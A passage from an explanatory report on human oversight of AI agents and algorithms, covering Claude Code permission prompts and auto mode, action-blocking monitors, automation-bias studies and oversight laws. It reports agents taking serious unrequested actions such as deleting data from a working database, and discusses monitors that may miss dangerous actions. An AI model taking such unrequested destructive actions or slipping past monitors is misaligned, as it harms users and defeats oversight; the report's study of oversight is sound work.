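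- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit what it produces or take over at any time.
- A consultant gives advice while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may not be able to take over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
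- An observer can read a record of what the agent does and switch it off in an emergency, but has no other control.

Operators and collaborators work under augmentation. Approvers work under something close to adjustable automation, because they act at only a few steps. Observers have automation with an off-switch. Consultants are harder to classify because they can comment throughout, as in augmentation, but only the agent can change the work.

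Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the user's role independently of the agent's capability. Developers can have a very capable agent ask permission before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. The paper's term "approver" is easy to misread, because an approver does not have to allow every command and so has far fewer chances to intervene than a user who does.

Many users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, have supervised it in that way. By default, the agent originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to an isolated environment, which takes effort to set up, or by turning off the permission checks,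 which the company calls unsafe in most situations.

The main ways of supervising an agent compare with the three designs as follows:

| Arrangement | What the user can do | What happens if the user does nothing | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Allow or refuse every command | The agent waits | Augmentation |
| Approve automatically, with the option to interrupt | Stop or redirect the agent at any time | The agent carries on | Augmentation if the user is watching, automation if not |
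| Run unattended | Read the result afterwards | The agent finishes | Automation, or adjustable automation if a person must accept the result before anyone uses it |

An interruption is useful only if it comes in time or if someone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels for regulated settings, distinguishes who has to approve an action, which is part of the agent's design, from whether anyone can reverse it, which depends on the action. A programmer who interrupts an agent too late can restore an earlier version of a file but can't recall an email to a customer.

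### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies have built on Claude. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

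More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. This makes sense, because someone who has just approved an action has little reason to interrupt it. But the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The rates of automatic approval and interruption are both averages over all sessions of users with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users could be watching closely while others have stopped looking.

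People most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical context or to correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. So a good share of interruptions probably added contextual information, the kind of intervention that helped in the better forecasting results.

The agent also stopped on its own, more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. When an agent asks, users don't have to notice the problem themselves, but this relies on the agent detecting that it needs help. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

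Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If people were intervening less only because they had become careless, the success rate would not be expected to rise. However, Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and better models, easier requests within the "hardest" category and better instructions could all have contributed.

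For agents built by other companies, Anthropic can see only individual actions, and it used Claude to classify nearly a million of them. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, ranging from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex work. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved in the work that is hardest to check.

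The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. But a customer may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample also counts actions rather than tasks, so a programming job with hundreds of edits has much more weight than a single customer enquiry.

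### Permission prompts, plans and a new default

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI system, the classifier, checks each action before the agent takes it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software returns to manual approval. This resembles selective automation, except that the AI system decides which actions need a person rather than which cases to diagnose or price.

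Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with data from the company's logs. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. The difference between prompts and plans is more informative. Users can respond to a plan by saying that the agent has misunderstood what they want, whereas a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with. People seem to use a chance to intervene when they have something to add. This favours adjustable automation over approval of every step. However, a rejected plan may need only a small revision, and the log can't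 show how many of the accepted plans should have been rejected.

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a working database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

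These percentages can mislead because they leave out unflagged sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind. The system flags 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and 3,000 automatic sessions, 72 of which do. The rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, as in Anthropic's data, but in this example auto mode has led to more harm overall. Users also chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's experiment on whether people notice dangerous commands does not have these problems.

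The new default will also make later logs harder to interpret. When people had to turn on automatic approval themselves, its use was some evidence of how much they trusted the agent. Now many people will have it because they never changed the setting. Anthropic said in October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, so a jump in automatic approval in late 2026 would not show that users had become more trusting.

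### What Anthropic's Economic Index counts as automation

Anthropic also publishes figures for "automation" and "augmentation" across all kinds of work in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its definitions differ from those used here. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations into five types and groups them into two categories:

- Automation covers directive use, where the user hands over a task, and feedback loops, where the user responds to the result and Claude tries again.
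- Augmentation covers task iteration, where the user and Claude develop the work together, as well as validation of the user's own work and learning.

In the chat service Claude.ai, augmentation made up 53% of conversations in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, is more automated. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation. That share fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that companies had started involving people more.

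Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition, doesn't give a new overall split. Its example of directive use is "translate this document", and its example of a feedback loop is a request to edit an email and then make it more casual. In both cases, a person normally reads the result and decides whether to use it. By the definitions used here, that is AI assistance, a form of augmentation. The remaining 47% of chat conversations in February are therefore not decisions that Claude made alone. API use may come closer to that, since software can send the request and act on the answer without anyone reading either.

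The same person may also give up more control in one product than in another. Producing a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a five-point scale, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. A gap remained between sessions that used the same model, so the product seems to affect how people divide the work, though different people may also prefer different products.

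On Claude.ai, people who signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, while in Claude Code experienced users turned on automatic approval more often. Both can be true because the first finding is about how much of a task people delegate and the second is about whether they approve each action. A programmer can discuss a program's design at length and still let the agent run every command without asking. Experience may not explain either difference, since long-standing users may have been different from the start and those who gave up on Claude are no longer in the data.

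### How much of its own research Anthropic hands to agents

Anthropic uses agents heavily in its own work, and in September 2026 it published a measure of their use in its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was at AL5.

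Work that Claude "leads" can still involve a person, who might be a consultant who gives frequent advice or an approver who hears from the agent twice a day. The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the speed of the change. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised all of it to AL4. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as messages and documents.

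People check only a tiny part of what these agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the month's more than a billion decisions. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of them to people. Mint does not report how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through, so the low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed dangerous actions.

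Counting how often people intervene would not show how much supervision agents need. If a company reported that people had stepped in on half of its agents' successful long tasks, the figure would leave out the tasks on which agents failed despite help. It would also count a one-line answer the same as a new plan.

Staff may not have time to supervise AI agents, even at a company that wants to supervise them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising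 AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Supervision also delays the agents, which spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today. Letting them continue without an answer would shorten the wait but lose the person's input. The waiting time alone doesn't show whether that would be worthwhile, because a wait for a routine approval looks the same in the log as a wait for a crucial fact.

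All these figures about agents are Anthropic's measurements of its own products, and the company sells agents, which are more attractive if they need little supervision. No outside group appears to have audited the figures. Anthropic cites a few independent studies of related questions. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2025 and found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. Neither finding confirms Anthropic's figures, although Sarkar's is consistent with the rise in automatic approval among experienced users.

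Feng and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could run. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a person who can only approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to reach that rate. An organisation could compare this with how much its staff intervene to see whether they step in too much or too little.

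## Whether human overseers catch errors, and what the law requires of them

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts does not measure how many bad requests users would catch. An intervention point protects against an error only if the person there notices it, has the authority and time to act, and makes the right change.

In an invented example, an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Its overseer notices 60% of the errors, can act in time on 80% of those, and makes the right change in 90% of the cases she acts on. She therefore corrects 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43% of the errors, or about 22. But she also reviews the 950 correct decisions, and if she wrongly changes 3% of them, she creates about 28 errors, so there are more errors in total than if she had not intervened.

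Let e be the algorithm's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. She reduces the number of errors only if

ce > f(1 − e).

An overseer who corrects 43% of an algorithm's errors can spoil up to 2.3% of its correct decisions before she does more harm than good if the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time, but only 0.4% if it is wrong 1% of the time. She therefore needs to be more restrained in overriding a more accurate algorithm. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and an overseer who prevents one wrongful arrest may be worth having even if she also makes several trivial mistakes.

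### Noticing the error

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms of automation bias, the tendency to check an algorithm's output too little. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, like a pilot who doesn't scan the instruments because no alarm has sounded. In a commission error, a person acts on bad advice despite evidence against it, like a doctor who orders an unnecessary biopsy because the software recommended one.

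Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that which of the two is more common depends partly on the kind of task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in monitoring and diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the correct answer, and aversion in forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong.

People don't always become careful after seeing how often a system fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

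Athey and colleagues predicted that a better AI could make employees less diligent. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

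One group of recruiters had no AI, and the other groups had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters assessed the first four applications without AI. They then had eight practice rounds with the AI they had been assigned, if any, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The last 32 applications counted towards the results. The table combines the results for the group without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.

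| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Score out of 10, including confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the weaker AI made recruiters more accurate than the 85% AI did, because they stayed attentive. The difference in time is clear, but the difference in correct decisions is only one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The result is borderline on the score that includes confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

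"Falling asleep" is also an odd description of what the recruiters did. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. If recruiters with the 85% AI had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. They lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching bad advice. An employer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have done better to automate the decision than to buy a worse AI.

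The experiment is better evidence that people adjust their effort to how good they think the AI is, as the fact-checkers did when GPT-4o was confident. Evidence from cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that studies disagree about whether partial automation makes drivers' mental workload unsuitable or leaves it about the same as in manual driving.

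### Errors that no single case reveals

Overseers have particular difficulty detecting discrimination, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. Suppose an AI recommends 60 of 100 men for interview and 45 of 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees only one woman's middling CV has no obvious reason to object to a recommendation to reject her, but an auditor who compares all 200 recommendations will find the problem quickly.

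A study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre combined an experiment with interviews and workshops. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. They were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, according to a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

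An earlier summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that these professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. They failed as a safeguard because they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. An overseer who ignores most advice for reasons unrelated to fairness will block some discriminatory recommendations, but will block fair ones just as often and may replace either kind with a decision based on their own prejudice.

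### A glitch that child-welfare workers worked around

De-Arteaga and colleagues found much better results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home or someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked an investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

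The county later discovered that a fault had made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording a zero instead of the actual count. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers could therefore compare the score workers saw with the score they should have seen, in real cases where planting errors would have been unethical.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked that way by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that deserved a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgment. The agency opened a case for the family after more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that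 range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for this. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so a false zero in the tool's inputs did not hide the family's history from them. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also had plenty of professional experience, but only a short application to judge from.

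The study is retrospective, so it can't establish which of these reasons mattered. It also treats the recalculated score as correct, although in some cases the records had changed since the call. For example, an investigation might have identified a different adult as the perpetrator, which would change the recalculated score. The researchers consider this a much smaller source of error than the glitch. Workers still investigated more than half of the families who had the mandatory label by mistake, so they reduced the harm from the glitch but didn't eliminate it.

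### Having the time and skill to take over

A worker who doubts a score can spend a few minutes reading the file, but an operator in a chemical plant may have to take control while the temperature is rising. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes taking control in such situations harder in several ways.

Operators lose physical skills that they don't use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, with few actions, but one who has only watched the controls for years may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Operators also forget how the process works, because people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. Yet the system hands over control when something has gone wrong, and the operator then needs more skill than usual.

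Operators who run a plant by hand keep track of its current state and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge notes that they may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this knowledge. A person who has to take over from an automatic system in seconds lacks this knowledge. The system may also have hidden a fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

Asking operators to watch more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes require operators to write down readings to keep their attention, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

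Her best-known objection applies to decisions as well as machinery. If an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, those people have no good way to check whether a particular decision is right. She calls such checking an "impossible task". The task is more feasible when the overseer has a separate source of information, as the Allegheny workers did, because a person can then recognise some errors without being the better judge overall.

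Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft, so her points about manual skill apply only partly to office work. But she also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. That concern applies rather well to office work, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same question about hotline workers who start after the tool is introduced.

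### Performance when the automation fails

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested part of this argument in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action rather than analysing information.

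Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, measures the pattern in each experiment. It is 1 if results rise with every increase in automation, −1 if they fall with every increase, and 0 if there is no overall trend. The table shows the averages.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown, when people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
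| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people describe it | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees have farther to fall. The evidence that automation lowers awareness is weaker, and the lower workload found with more automation could be due to chance. The method measures only how consistently the results go in one direction, so an organisation can't use it to work out how much performance it would lose in a breakdown.

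The trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments that compared help in analysing information with help in choosing an action. Average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers therefore recommend that people who may have to take over keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

However, only two of those six experiments seem to have measured what happened after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both, so the −0.90 is worth following up but not settled. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and none gave participants practice with failures beforehand.

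These breakdowns were also easier to recognise than many algorithmic errors, because the automation stopped working and people had to do the job themselves. When a lending algorithm wrongly rejects an applicant, its output looks like any other, so any loss of skill matters only if the bank's overseer first notices the error.

### Making the right change

Giving overseers more authority does not help if they use it badly. Green reviews evidence from several American jurisdictions where judges had the authority that oversight policies call for, but often used it to detain defendants despite an algorithm's recommendation to release them. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

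An algorithm can also influence people who don't follow its recommendation. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and others made simulated bail or sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made them give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A judge could disagree with the score and still think mostly about risk.

Green cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's predictions did not help people use them better and sometimes made people trust wrong predictions more. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output has worked better. They can then compare the recommendation with their own view, but they have to do the work on every case. Training reduces automation bias somewhat but does not eliminate it, even when people are told explicitly to verify the system.

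De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. Accountability may help with inattention, but it could lead to worse decisions if people fear blame for only one kind of mistake. For example, a judge may face public anger over a crime by a released defendant but none over an unnecessary detention.

### Which designs the law permits

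Lawmakers still turn to human oversight. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world on government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

The best-known rule of the first kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

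Article 22 does not affect a retailer's demand forecast, because the forecast is not a decision about a person. A bank's loan decision clearly is. If employees set the weights in a lending model and it then decides each application alone, the bank has adjustable automation, but the decision is probably still solely automated for the applicant, because nobody has considered that person individually.

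Green objects that Article 22, read literally, lets an organisation escape the restriction by having someone click "approve". European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance saying that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice also narrowed the loophole in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

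Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and disregard its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

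Under Article 14, a firm could generally let a system run without a person approving each decision, as long as a competent person monitors it and can step in. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

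California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, adopted in 2025, apply to dismissals as well as hiring, pay and promotion. They count a human as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer without such a reviewer may still automate these decisions, but must notify workers in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

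Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the version that Green surveyed, is stricter. For federal decisions with high or very high impact, it requires "specific human intervention points" during the process, and a person must make the final decision.

| Rule | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception | Treated like automation if nobody considers the individual case | Allowed if the review is more than a token gesture |
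| EU AI Act, Article 14, for high-risk systems | Not allowed without human oversight during use | Allowed if overseers can also disregard the output and stop the system | Allowed if overseers have the same powers |
| California's privacy regulations | Allowed with extra duties | Same as automation unless a qualified person reviews the decision | Allowed without those duties if the reviewer meets the three conditions |
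| Canada's directive, for high-impact decisions | Not allowed | Allowed only if a person makes the final decision | Allowed if a person makes the final decision |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. California's definition comes closest to describing a capable reviewer, but an employer could satisfy it with someone who has the required knowledge and authority yet misses most errors.

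Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. That can be a useful warning, but setting reviewers a target for disagreement can add errors. If an algorithm is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who has to disagree 10% of the time will overturn a correct decision in at least 8% of all cases.

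### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, and as a result, an agency that can point to a human overseer can more easily adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, and more easily blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

His example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give detectives a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

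Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a case about a risk score used in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence.

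One reply is that Green generalises too far about people's abilities. He mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to "the vast majority" of the research, but the workers in that study had access to the original records, knew how to read them and had time to do so, while many of the people in the less successful studies had only the facts that the algorithm had already used. A law could require that overseers have this access, knowledge and time. However, evidence from one county with a particular glitch can't show how often the same conditions would work elsewhere.

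Accountability is another reason to involve a person, even one who catches few errors. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want an official who can explain the decision and answer for it. But Detroit shows how easily this goes wrong. If that official did not choose the system and can't change it, holding them responsible protects the people who chose it. The argument for accountability is stronger if the responsible person is whoever approved the system's use.

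The right to contest a decision has a more practical advantage, because it brings in new information. An applicant may know that the debt on her record belongs to somebody with the same name, which a reviewer who has only the record could not find out. Green objects that many people don't know they can appeal or don't have the time, and that a correction may arrive after they have lost the flat or the job. That is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, especially for urgent decisions, but not against offering them.

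Green agrees that training and tools could bring some improvement, though he says how much is an open question. He doubts that they can solve the underlying problem, for much the same reason as Bainbridge. She suggested practical remedies, such as letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, practising rare faults on a simulator, and designing systems to fail obviously. She also saw that this could be expensive, since operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice and may therefore need the most training.

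Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. If they can't produce the evidence, they should not use it. His proposal does not remove the overseers, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. It would also catch the biased hiring AI that individual recruiters are badly placed to recognise.

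An agency could gather some of that evidence by giving overseers past cases, some of which contain known errors. It would have to count the correct decisions they wrongly change as well as the errors they catch. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a live system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, so the test should be kept separate from real decisions. People who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than they do in their normal work, so if overseers do badly on the test, the agency has little reason to rely on them.
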